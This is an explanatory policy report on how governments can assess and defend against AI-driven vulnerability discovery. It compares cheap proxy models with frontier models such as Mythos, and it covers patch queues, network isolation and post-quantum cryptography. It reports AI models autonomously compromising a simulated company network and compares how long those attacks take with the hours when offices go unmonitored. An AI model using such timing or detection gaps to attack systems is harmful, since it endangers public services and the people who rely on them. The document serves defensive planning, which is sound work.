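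A clean result from a weaker model is more reassuring the more often that model finds existing flaws. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten cheap models, with four passes each, on 95 published flaws that AISLE's system had discovered. The median model found 81 per cent of the flaws in JavaScript code, which is used mostly for websites, but only 31 per cent of those in C, which is used for operating systems and much other infrastructure.

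Suppose, for illustration, that an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a program contains one serious flaw. If a model that catches 81 per cent of such flaws finds nothing, the chance falls to 16 per cent. If the model catches 31 per cent, the chance falls only to 41 per cent, so a clean result on C code would barely change the official's mind.

Even these detection rates are probably higher than the models would achieve in a real search. The benchmark specified which files to examine, and it contains only flaws that an AI system had already found. Schneier and David Lie write in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models work best on software like that in their training data. Regional banking software and industrial control systems are less like that data, and governments depend on a lot of both.

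### An attack path that needs three flaws

An attacker often has to use several flaws in a row, which gives the defender several chances to block the way. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the proxy finds 60 per cent of the flaws that the stronger model would find, and the owners fix all of them. One attack path needs three flaws, so fixing any one of them closes it. If the proxy's misses are independent of each other, the path survives only when the proxy missed all three flaws:

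0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent

Now suppose the system has ten such paths with no flaws in common. The chance that all ten are closed is 0.936 to the tenth power, or about 52 per cent. That leaves a 48 per cent chance that at least one is still open, which is all an attacker needs, even though the rehearsal has cut the expected number of open paths from ten to 0.64.

| Flaws found | Share of those fixed | One path survives | At least one of ten survives |
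|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All | 6.4% | 48% |
| 70% | All | 2.7% | 24% |
| 80% | All | 0.8% | 8% |
| 60% | Half | 34% | 98% |
| 80% | Half | 22% | 91% |

In this example, fixing every flaw that a mediocre proxy finds helps far more than using a better proxy and fixing half of what it finds. That should worry governments, because patches for the flaws Mythos found lagged far behind the reports of them.

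### Why the hardest flaws may be missed together

The calculation assumed that missing one flaw makes the proxy no more likely to miss the next, but in practice some flaws are hard for almost every model. With the most helpful setting in HoF-Bench, all ten models missed the same 11 flaws, nine of them in C. If the models' misses had been independent, the chance that all ten would miss even one flaw in common would have been only about 3 per cent. *QuiLL* (2025), an earlier study of vulnerability detection, likewise found some flaws that nearly every model explained correctly and others that no model did.

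Simecek and colleagues speculate that this is because the code that handles an outsider's input in a web application is often in the file being examined, whereas the evidence for a flaw in a large C program may be spread over many functions elsewhere. If they are right, an attack path that runs entirely through such a program could consist of three flaws that are hard to find for the same reason.

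This assumption changes the invented example a lot. Suppose half the paths consist of easy flaws, which the proxy finds 90 per cent of the time, and half consist of hard flaws, which it finds 30 per cent of the time. The proxy still finds 60 per cent of flaws on average, but the chance that a given path survives rises from 6.4 to 17 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten survives rises from 48 to 85 per cent. In the extreme case, the proxy finds every flaw on 60 per cent of the paths and none on the rest, so at least one path almost certainly survives. The surviving paths are also the ones a stronger model is best placed to use.

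Dependence can also help the defender. If all ten paths begin with the same flaw, fixing it closes them all. With the original 60 per cent, the chance that any path stays open then falls from 48 to 33 per cent. Officials who know which entry points many attacks would share should therefore search those most thoroughly.

### What could India's 60 per cent mean?

CERT-In's estimate of its proxy models would fit the example directly only if it measured the share of the flaws found by Mythos that the proxies also find. Officials have said nothing to suggest that it did. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) quotes Krishnan as saying the models were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos", which could refer to several quite different measurements.

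A tester might compare a weaker model with a stronger one by counting the flaws each finds. But if each finds 100 flaws and they have only 60 in common, the weaker model has matched the stronger one's count while finding only 60 per cent of the same flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, GLM-5.3 found more security flaws than any other model but still missed about 40 per cent of the combined total.

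The figure might instead refer to average progress through a simulated attack. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 made 60 per cent as much progress as the leading American models, but it never produced the most severe kind of exploit. The figure might also refer to the length of task that a model can complete. At AISI's doubling times of 4.7 and 8 months, a model that manages tasks 60 per cent as long is about three and a half to six months behind. That lag is plausible for the open-weight models of July, but this does not show that CERT-In measured it.

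It is also unclear what CERT-In compared its models with. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reported in May that companies including Infosys were testing their software's vulnerability to Mythos in a secure environment. The wording doesn't make clear whether the companies ran Mythos itself or only prepared for it. If nobody in India had run Mythos, CERT-In must have based its estimate on published scores or expert judgement.

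Mythos is an inconsistent benchmark in any case. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, by the security company Tenable, reports that the number of flaws Mythos found varied by as much as 30 per cent between runs. If Mythos found 100 flaws in one run and 70 in the next, a proxy that found 60 would score 60 per cent against the first run and 86 per cent against the second. That difference is as large as the whole rise in CERT-In's estimate between July and November.

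For others to check the claim, CERT-In would have to publish an experiment they could repeat. Since November it has been able to run one on public code, which doesn't need to be kept secret. It could give Mythos and the proxies the same software, harness and token budget, run each several times, and have people check which reported flaws are real. The useful result would be the share of Mythos's confirmed flaws that the proxies also found, broken down by severity and programming language, along with the rate of false alarms. CERT-In would also need to name the versions it used, including which Mythos model.

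It would also have to give the number of flaws in the test, because a score of 60 per cent on 50 flaws is compatible with a true rate from about 46 to 72 per cent. An attacker could not learn from any of these figures where a particular flaw is.

### Did small models reproduce Mythos's findings?

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE's founder, Fort, published *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which seemed to show that a weaker model could do much of the same work. Fort tested eight small, mostly open-weight models on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight detected the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, including a model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. One fully explained the subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and another explained part of it.

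The models had a lot of help. Fort gave them only the vulnerable function, cut from the operating system's code, so they did not have to search for it. He also gave them some background on how the FreeBSD function worked, and for OpenBSD, the prompt pointed to the kind of arithmetic error involved. Fort says the results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in an independent search. The models could not run code, and he tested whether they could discuss an exploit, but not whether they could build a working one.

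He argues that a good harness narrows the search anyway, so the model's intelligence matters less than the system around it. The dispute is over whether a cheap harness can narrow the search, or whether that is the hard part and requires a model like Mythos.

Readers soon raised the problem of false alarms. One reader gave a small model the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran the same test three times with each model. Only one model consistently identified the repaired code as safe, and three reported a flaw every time. A model that labels all code vulnerable will "find" any flaw it is shown, so the eight successes are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

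The security company Semgrep then made the models search. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes giving five models, including the flagship models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file that contained each flaw, with eight attempts apiece. None gave a fully correct answer. The results improved when Semgrep showed them only the function:

| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
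|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, 7 April | One function, with background or a hint | All 8 models found it | 1 of 8 explained it fully |
| Semgrep, 17 April | One function, no hint | The 3 flagship models identified it every time | No model reliable |
| Semgrep, 17 April | One whole file | Partly correct at best | Partly correct at best |
| Fort, 14 April | One whole file, with a harness | All 6 models found it at least once in 3 runs | No result reported |

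A penetration tester's essay, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, says the models in Semgrep's test mostly failed even when Semgrep gave them only the function. The table shows that they did better than that on the FreeBSD flaw. Semgrep also did not test Mythos, and it used a simple prompt without the kind of harness that Fort considers essential.

Fort had already tried such a harness on a whole codebase, three days before Semgrep published its results. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that had one of OpenAI's cheapest models examine every file in the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of reports passed the scanner's checks, and Fort's team looked closely at the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. Several were real, previously unreported errors, and FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed some of them. Model fees for the whole project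 were less than $100, not counting the reviewers' time.

Cheap models can find real flaws in a whole codebase. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar examined how many flaws such models overlook and how much work they make for the people who check their reports. clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two small open-weight models on the roughly 50 files around the FreeBSD flaw. Both models missed the flaw on the full run. One produced 30 reports, only one of which described a real error, and that error was not the FreeBSD flaw. The models usually caught the flaw when clearbluejar reran the relevant steps on the right file, so the original misses were largely bad luck, and the false alarms were the more lasting problem.

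Searching is expensive for Mythos too. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos* notes that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about 1,000 runs that cost $20,000 in total. It is therefore misleading to compare a cheap model's price for examining one function with Mythos's price for searching an operating system.

Most parties to the dispute have a commercial interest in it. AISLE and Semgrep sell products for finding flaws, and Anthropic sells Mythos. The penetration tester says that Bruce Schneier, who cited AISLE's work when he called Mythos hype, apparently advises AISLE.

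A ministry wants to know whether Mythos would still find much after weaker tools have searched, and two later results address this more directly. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a small and heavily examined program for transferring data. Other AI scanners had already found a dozen or more flaws in it, and Mythos then found only one, of low severity. In the Firefox browser, which is far larger, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in April. Two programs are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a rehearsal with a weaker model could leave little for a stronger one to find in small, well-maintained software and much more in a large system.

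### How to make a proxy test more informative

The simplest improvement is to run the proxy more than once. In HoF-Bench, each model found about 12 to 20 more of the 95 flaws in four passes than in one. On average, a single pass found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in four. However, repeated passes do not help with a flaw that the model never recognises. More time also helps with longer tasks. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, quotes Albert Ziegler of the security company XBOW, who says that cheap models can now overtake frontier ones if they get more time, whereas half a year earlier they would have got lost.

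Better harnesses seem to help weak models most, which is useful for governments that have access only to weak models. Galea Curmi and Wilde compared a minimal prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of how the program's functions connect. With the instructions and map, the severity-weighted score for flaws found rose by 86 per cent for the small model Gemma, by 36 per cent for the mid-range GLM-5.1 and by 2 per cent for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison. But GLM-5.1 found fewer flaws with the map than with the instructions alone, 42 per run compared with 71.5. The harness therefore has to suit the model, and testers should try several before drawing conclusions from any of them.

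A harness can also cut false alarms. clearbluejar added a step in which the same model checked whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, which reduced the 30 reports to five. But such filters can reject real flaws. Galea Curmi and Wilde reviewed 1,232 reports that the models had rejected on a second look and found that 680 described real flaws. Many were duplicates of reports the models had kept, but the filter lost about a tenth of the real flaws altogether. A team with enough reviewers should sample the rejected reports.

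Expert guidance is worth having because the models did much better when somebody had already picked out the right function, which is why Fort's first experiment looked so good. Engineers who know a tax system's or power grid's software could point the proxy at the parts that handle outside data. The evidence for this is indirect, since the testers in these experiments already knew where the flaw was, and a real expert may guess wrong. Part of the budget should still go to places that nobody suspects.

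Using several models together catches some flaws that any one of them misses. In HoF-Bench, twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. But in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), combining models added almost nothing, because only two of 56 flaws could be repaired by one model but not by the others. That study used older models and tested repair, so the newer results on discovery are the better guide. Still, all ten HoF-Bench models together missed some of the flaws.

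Officials can also use two models to estimate roughly how many flaws both have missed. Suppose one model finds 60 flaws and the other finds 50, with 40 in common (these numbers are also invented). The first model caught 40 of the second's 50, or 80 per cent. If it catches 80 per cent of all flaws, then the 60 it found are 80 per cent of a total of 75. The two models found 70 between them, so about five remain. This estimate assumes that the models miss flaws independently, but both tend to miss the hard ones, so officials should treat five as a minimum.

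A government can measure its proxy by testing it on flaws that a frontier model has already found. Once Anthropic or a partner has published a flaw, the test team can check whether the proxy finds it in the old version of the software and doesn't report it in the repaired version. Fort's second experiment did this with the FreeBSD flaw, and five of the six models detected it in at least two of three runs and never raised a false alarm about it. The flaws should be more recent than the proxy's training data, or the proxy may reproduce the published answer from memory. The test is still likely to overstate the proxy's ability, because developers publish the flaws that maintainers have fixed and hold back the rest.

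An exercise can start with the attacker already inside the network, so that the result does not depend on whether the weaker model can break in. The organisers give the model an ordinary employee's login and watch how far it gets and who notices. This is realistic, because the AI agents that entered Indian organisations in 2026 used passwords that people had left exposed. In *Mythos*, O'Connor and Roccia also recommend designing networks on the assumption that they will be breached, and note that protective measures markedly reduced models' success on ExploitGym, a benchmark for building exploits.

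A proxy's failure inside the network gives little reassurance, however, because the next model may succeed, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. Organisers can partly work around this problem by letting the proxy past any step where it gets stuck, so that the exercise tests the later defences too. They can then measure the defenders instead of the model, for example by timing how long they take to notice the intruder and cut it off. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours on Zero Energy, so a team that takes two days to react would probably be too late.

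## Which defences can be prepared without the model?

A government can prepare most of its defences without a frontier model. An attacker who has such a model still needs to reach a system, get past its login and stay unnoticed long enough to do damage. Measures that make those steps harder also protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. The main limit is the number of people available to install fixes and replace old systems.

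### What the cyber agencies advise

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement to business leaders. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence within months. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) lists five actions:

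1. Cut unnecessary access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need them.
2. Install security updates faster, especially on operational systems with long update cycles.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive support.
4. Limit who can use critical systems, require strong proof of identity and review permissions regularly.
5. Test response plans and train staff, on the assumption that attackers will sometimes get in.

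Two of the six signatories, the NSA and CISA, reportedly had Mythos Preview by then, but an organisation can carry out all five actions without any AI model. The agencies also urge defenders to use AI tools, and they acknowledge that none of the five actions is new. The statement sets no deadlines or targets, so a minister cannot use it to judge whether a department is moving fast enough.

Britain's NCSC told organisations on 1 December to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier. By then, two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC's Peter Haigh expected open-weight models to have similar cyber capability during 2027. He assumed a lag of four to six months. Irregular's tests suggested a lag of about eight months for long attacks, which would still put the date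 in 2027.

### How each measure works

Disconnecting a system from the internet protects it even against a zero-day, because an outsider can no longer send it anything directly. New Zealand's NCSC considers this especially important for administrators' login pages, old systems and the computers that control physical equipment. The first step is to list every system and find which are reachable from the internet. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that, for each system that has to stay online, Britain's NCSC asks whether the organisation knows the system is exposed, maintains it fast enough, could detect suspicious activity there, and could isolate and restore it.

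Agencies can put staff-only services behind a virtual private network (VPN), which makes users log in before they can reach those services. The VPN's entry point remains exposed and may have flaws, but an agency then has one product to patch urgently instead of dozens. A public tax portal has to stay reachable, so it depends more on the other measures.

Strong identity checks make a stolen password less useful. A passkey, for example, is a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page cannot capture it. The NCSC recommends passkeys where possible and a second proof of identity elsewhere. Its annual review found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid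 accounts, often depend on stolen logins. An organisation can reduce the other two, attacks on public-facing applications and on remote services, by exposing fewer systems and patching the rest.

Passkeys do not protect the keys that programs use to log in to one another, such as those AI agents used against Indian organisations. Organisations have to deal with exposed keys separately.

Isolation limits how far an intruder can go. Engineers divide a network so that a login for one part does not open the others, and they plan how to cut off a compromised machine while keeping essential services running. Zero Energy had three separately administered parts, but the Astra models still obtained the research network's main administrator credential, partly through a misconfigured router. Dividing a network therefore mainly slows an attacker down, which is useful if someone is monitoring the network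 for intrusions.

Monitoring can catch an attack that uses an unknown flaw because it detects unusual behaviour, such as an ordinary employee's account copying stored passwords at night. But an office that closes at 17:00 and reopens at 09:00 leaves its network unwatched for 16 hours, slightly longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy. Over a weekend the gap is 64 hours, well over the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed. A small agency could share a night-time monitoring team with others, or authorise its provider to disconnect machines without waiting for a manager.

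Recovery depends on backups that an intruder cannot reach and that staff have practised restoring. Drills often show that a backup is incomplete, or that nobody knows which system to restart first. Officials also need to decide in advance which services must continue. On 27 November the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, announced disruption to some online services and later confirmed a cyberattack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that regular payments continued and that the department promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the disruption. The department has not explained why payments continued, so it is too early to credit isolation or planning.

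Old systems are the hardest to protect, because their makers may no longer issue patches. The NCSC wants organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Until then, they should assume that an attacker may already control it. Administrators should therefore avoid logging in to it with passwords that also work on other systems. If a machine controls a water pump or a power line, disconnecting it from the internet is usually more realistic than switching it off. Some of the energy sector's old equipment was never meant to be online.

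### When flaws arrive faster than repairs

The NCSC expects software makers to issue a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, blames these flaws on "technical debt", the backlog of faults that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) says that skilled people can already use AI to exploit this backlog at scale. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC expects a "forced correction" in every type of software, including open-source programs and online services.

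Suppose, as an invented example, that such a wave brings an agency reports of 80 serious flaws a week when it can fix only 50. The queue grows by 30 a week, so 360 flaws are waiting after 12 weeks. If the agency works in order of arrival, a new flaw then waits just over seven weeks for its turn. Even if reports fall to 40 a week after the wave, the agency clears only ten more than it receives each week and needs another 36 weeks to catch up.

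Now suppose that a quarter of the flaws are in internet-facing systems. If the agency repairs flaws in order of arrival, 90 of the 360 waiting flaws will be in systems that an outsider can reach. If it repairs those systems first instead, it can fix all 20 of their new flaws each week and spend the rest of its capacity on internal systems. The queue will be just as long, but none of the waiting flaws will be directly exposed to the internet.

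| Invented case | Flaws per week needing staff | Waiting after 12 weeks | Waiting on internet-facing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 360 | 90 |
| Internet-facing first | 80 | 360 | 0 |
| Internet-facing first, twice as many flaws | 160 | 1,320 | 0 |
| Internet-facing first, three times as many flaws | 240 | 2,280 | 120 |
| Automatic updates handle half | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking flaws is no longer enough once exposed systems alone produce more than the 50 a week the agency can repair. The agency then has to expose fewer systems or find more repair capacity. Retiring old software also helps. If old software accounts for 30 of the 80 weekly flaws, retiring it cuts new flaws to 50 a week, and the queue stops growing.

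The internal flaws still waiting to be fixed are dangerous because an intruder who gets in with a stolen password could try any of the 360. An agency that ranks flaws by exposure alone should monitor its internal network closely and move systems such as payroll or patient records up the list. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, which advises a small government with similar problems, prioritises critical business applications alongside internet-facing systems. It also says that not every vulnerability needs immediate action.

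Ranking the flaws also takes staff time. Reviewers upheld the "high" or "critical" rating on only 62 per cent of the Mythos Preview reports they checked. If the agency's 80 weekly flaws were unchecked reports of similar quality, about 50 would be serious, which is as many as it can fix. Good checking could therefore stop the queue from growing, but only if different people check the reports and install the repairs.

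The NCSC recommends switching on automatic updates where possible, including on devices with built-in software. Where organisations can't do that, it suggests a ranking method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. This method ranks repairs by factors such as whether attackers already use the flaw and what a break-in would disrupt. Automatic updates save the most work, but a faulty one can stop a service. An agency can reduce that risk by updating a few machines first and the rest an hour or two later. No outside supplier sends updates for code that a ministry wrote itself, so the ministry's own programmers have to repair it.

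A seven-week queue would probably be far too long for exposed systems. In 2025 the NCSC judged that the time between a flaw's disclosure and attackers' use of it had shrunk to days. According to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*, AI could cut this to hours. Since then, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has built working Firefox exploits from published fixes for about $1,000 each.

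Installing updates quickly can't help before a patch exists, and Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If an attacker finds the flaw in that time, even an agency that installs every update within an hour has to rely on limited exposure, isolation and monitoring. Patching within hours matters most once a fix is public.

### Acting on developers' disclosures about cryptography

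In December 2026 the US government asked organisations to prepare for a threat that AI developers had described to it but that was not yet widespread. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography protects data such as bank transfers and military messages by scrambling it so that only someone with the right key can read it.

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA responded in a joint statement on 2 December. They had assessed the discoveries with the technology companies and concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. But they expected criminals and hostile states to get similar AI capabilities eventually, and urged industry and government to upgrade sooner.

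The same day, the NSA sent more detailed advice to agencies that work with national security systems. It told them to move hardware and software to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks from ordinary computers and future quantum computers. It also told them to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. The NCSC recommends the same two precautions for old software, and an agency can take them without knowing exactly what the AI models discovered.

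Waiting for proof of an attack before replacing encryption would be particularly damaging, because spies already copy encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An agency loses nothing if it patches a flaw before anyone exploits it, but new encryption does not protect files that somebody has already copied. It therefore makes sense to start with information that must stay secret for decades, such as the identities of intelligence sources.

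The joint statement does not name the affected systems or set technical requirements and deadlines, according to The Paypers. There are good reasons not to publish an attack method, but unless Washington shares more in private, a foreign ministry that uses the same encryption can't check the reassurance or tell which of its systems to upgrade first. A government that has only Anthropic's description of Mythos has the same difficulty.

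Britain responded a day later but kept its timetable. The NCSC told organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complicated technology to focus on completing the most important upgrades by 1 January 2031. For now, it told them to adopt its recommended settings for Transport Layer Security, which encrypts web traffic, and to find out what their cloud providers plan to do. It advised most users to take a "measured approach" and improve their general security. That seems sensible, because a rushed change of encryption can break systems, and the staff who make it may also be the ones who install urgent patches.

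Post-quantum encryption may also need replacing. CBS News reports that, two days before the joint statement, Anthropic announced a method that quantum computers could use against it. A group that reviews such research considered the threat largely hypothetical for now. Still, the announcement is a reason to record where each system uses encryption and to make that encryption easy to replace. An agency could then respond much faster whichever method turns out to be weak.

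### Banks and other financial firms

Banks appear in nearly every government's plans for frontier AI. RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that Reuters and the Financial Times reported concern about how Mythos could affect banks, their regulators and the global banking system. India's finance minister called in the heads of the country's banks within weeks of the model's announcement.

The American joint statement of December lists financial services among the critical sectors, alongside energy, healthcare, communications and technology. The administration promised to work much more closely with companies in these sectors and to give infrastructure providers the information and capabilities they need for upgrades, but it did not set a date. In the meantime, a bank can begin by finding out which of its payment systems, cash machines and outside suppliers use encryption that it may have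 to replace.

Financial firms have had very different starting points. JPMorganChase, a Glasswing launch partner, could search its own systems with Mythos Preview from April. The US executive order of June listed community banks among the organisations that should get help with access, but it did not give them the model or extra staff. Banks depend on one another's payments and often on the same software suppliers, so a regulator can't judge the sector by its best-prepared members. The regulator could ask each bank how quickly it installs a critical patch and when it last restored its payment records from a backup, and could check the answers without any model.

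### Are the known measures enough?

Officials and security specialists largely agree on the measures themselves. They disagree about whether organisations can apply them quickly enough.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames Britain's vulnerability on decades of neglect more than on any new method of attack. In a November speech he said that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at an unprecedented scale, but that AI had not created new ways to attack the country (The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). Haigh said that the tools and standards needed to protect the country already exist (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*).

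Recent attacks give this view some support. From September 2026 the NCSC recorded a marked rise in attacks that used AI models together with ordinary hacking tools. It found that these attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper, but that the weaknesses involved were not new and the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. An organisation that had already fixed those weaknesses would probably have kept these attackers out. However, the finding is based on attackers using the tools of autumn 2026, so it is weaker evidence of what someone with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6 Astra could do.

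*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes several specialists who think established security practice can largely control the danger. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, recommends monitoring AI agents, limiting their permissions and detecting abnormal behaviour, though he admits this sacrifices some capability and speed. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, objects that when Anthropic's chief executive warned about agents taking over the internet, he never explained how they would do so or avoid the police. These specialists were mostly responding to fears about runaway AI. Their arguments are less reassuring for a small hospital facing a criminal with a capable model, because AI companies can restrict their own agents but not the criminal's.

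Whitehouse described the opposing worry in October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. He feared that AI would reveal how vulnerable organisations were and that they would lack the capacity to sort the flaws and respond. He predicted in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* that some organisations would use AI to defend themselves while "a whole swathe of the economy" could not. He still expected Britain to be much better off in the end. As an NCSC official, he supports the agency's advice but doubts that everyone can follow it in time.

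Patches close the flaws they fix, and the exploits that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox updates would work only on copies that had not yet received those updates. MeriTalk quotes Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik telling American officials in May that an organisation could be "compliant, fully patched" and still gain nothing from it, which is too strong if taken literally. Rosiek recommends more spending on recovery, which his company sells, but the advice is sound for attacks that use a flaw with no patch. At the same event Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official, argued for strong identity checks, because an attacker has to get into the network first.

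The NCSC's Whitehouse also warns that patching alone will not always be enough, because unsupported products can't receive updates. Haigh warned that the newest models might break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's Cyber Essentials or Cyber Assessment Framework. Both existed before these models, so the networks that most worry him belong to companies that have not yet done what the NCSC was already asking.

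A lack of money and staff explains part of that failure. Florian Pouchet of the consultancy Wavestone told ITPro that the most exposed businesses are often in less regulated sectors, where security tends to be less mature. The NCSC, the national response team, also has limited capacity. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of attacks, and 337 needed its support. More AI-assisted attacks were then reported to it in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may come from better reporting after the agency published guidance on such attacks that month. But if most of it is real, organisations that rely on the NCSC for help may have to wait.

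The British government has started to pay for more shared capacity. According to The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years*, a new centre for exposed systems and vulnerabilities will get £70 million, and a programme called the National Cyber Shield will start with £60 million. A planned law will also require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Faster reports help others prepare, but they don't help a clinic with one technician install patches any sooner.

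Shared services could help organisations that cannot hire a security team more than another set of instructions. If 100 clinics run the same booking software on their own machines, 100 technicians have to install each update. If one competent provider runs it for all of them, a single team can install the updates and monitor the system overnight. The provider becomes a more attractive target, and a break-in could affect every clinic at once, so it needs strong isolation between customers and a tested way to restore them separately. Even so, a shared service is probably less risky for these organisations than running exposed software that nobody updates.

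A government could test which side of the dispute is closer to the truth by measuring how long its agencies take to install critical patches on internet-facing systems, with separate figures for small bodies. If most patch within a day, Horne's demand for urgency is realistic. If small councils and hospitals routinely need weeks, telling them to patch within hours will achieve little until they have more staff, automatic updates or fewer systems to maintain.

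## What does access add, and how can a government secure it?

A government with access to a frontier model can use it to look for flaws in its own systems, including some that weaker models miss. European agencies that gained access in 2026 found real flaws this way. But the findings help only if people check them and fix the flaws, and many flaws that frontier models have found have not been fixed. The developer or its government can also withdraw the model, so a government that relies on it needs a guarantee of continued access, a substitute or both.

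### What European agencies found

The EU obtained access to OpenAI's cyber models in July 2026 after months of approaches, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. ENISA used one of them to examine the code of an EU project and found four flaws. The most serious, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program let users activate or recover an account through a link but did not check whether someone had already used it. An attacker might be able to reuse an old link to reset the password and take over the account. All four flaws now have fixes.

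Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, published six flaws on 5 September in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. These routers connect networks to the internet, so an attacker who controls one is well placed to enter the network behind it. CERT Polska used OpenAI models to suggest possible flaws, then tested each suggestion on real systems.

ENISA also worked with CERT-EU, which defends the EU institutions' own networks. Their November review covered 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them, slightly higher than the 90.6 per cent that reviewers confirmed among Mythos Preview's reports in May. A high rate means maintainers waste little time on false alarms, but it doesn't show how many flaws the models missed, or whether a model that anyone can download would have found the same ones.

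### How much the restricted models add

The software security company Echo compared restricted and open-weight models on the same code, three open-source libraries. It gave each model the same harness and ran automated tests on findings rated high or critical, to see whether it could trigger the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three AI Models Agree on Just One of 121 Potential Code Flaws* gives the results:

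| Model | Findings that passed the test | Cost of the search | Cost per passed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (restricted) | 25 | $303 | $12.10 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 9 | $22 | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (through OpenAI's programme for vetted teams) | 8 | $30 | $3.80 |

Mythos produced 25 of the 42 findings that passed, so access to it more than doubled the total. Some of the 42 may be the same flaw found by two models, and no maintainer had confirmed any of them.

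The weaker models were still useful. In one library, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that the other two models missed, and in another, GPT-5.6 Sol produced six of the seven findings that passed. A government that gains access to Mythos therefore has a good reason to keep its other models.

Echo also counted 121 potential issues before testing, only one of which was flagged by all three models. This small overlap probably exaggerates how much the models differ, because two models rarely raise the same false alarm. Each model also ran only once, and a second run might have caught what the first missed. For the price of its Mythos search, Echo could have run GLM-5.3 almost 14 times. Repeated passes found more flaws in HoF-Bench, but Echo did not test whether they would close the gap between the models.

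Models that anyone can buy can also find serious flaws in the equipment that governments worry about most. The security company Forescout built a system around generally available Claude models and examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that industrial and medical equipment uses to communicate over a network. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left* (2026) reports that Forescout confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new. About half of the new ones were high or critical severity. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300 to run.

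Forescout's researchers wrote 32 scanning rules from their earlier investigations of such software, an advantage that a ministry might lack. Even so, the system rediscovered only 33 of 82 known flaws, about 40 per cent. It was best at finding memory errors and had more trouble with logic or design flaws, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict. The reusable link that ENISA found was a logic flaw, so a stronger model may be most useful for flaws of this kind, though one example is weak evidence.

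In Forescout's project, the automated analysis took about 10 hours and checking the results took about 80. A better model might raise fewer false alarms, but an agency would still need people to confirm the model's findings.

### Access without repairs

When CISA gained full access to Mythos Preview in June, it reportedly had no clear White House guidance on the model. Without guidance, an agency must decide for itself which systems to scan first, who may see the results and how quickly the systems' owners must act. A government can settle these questions before it has the model.

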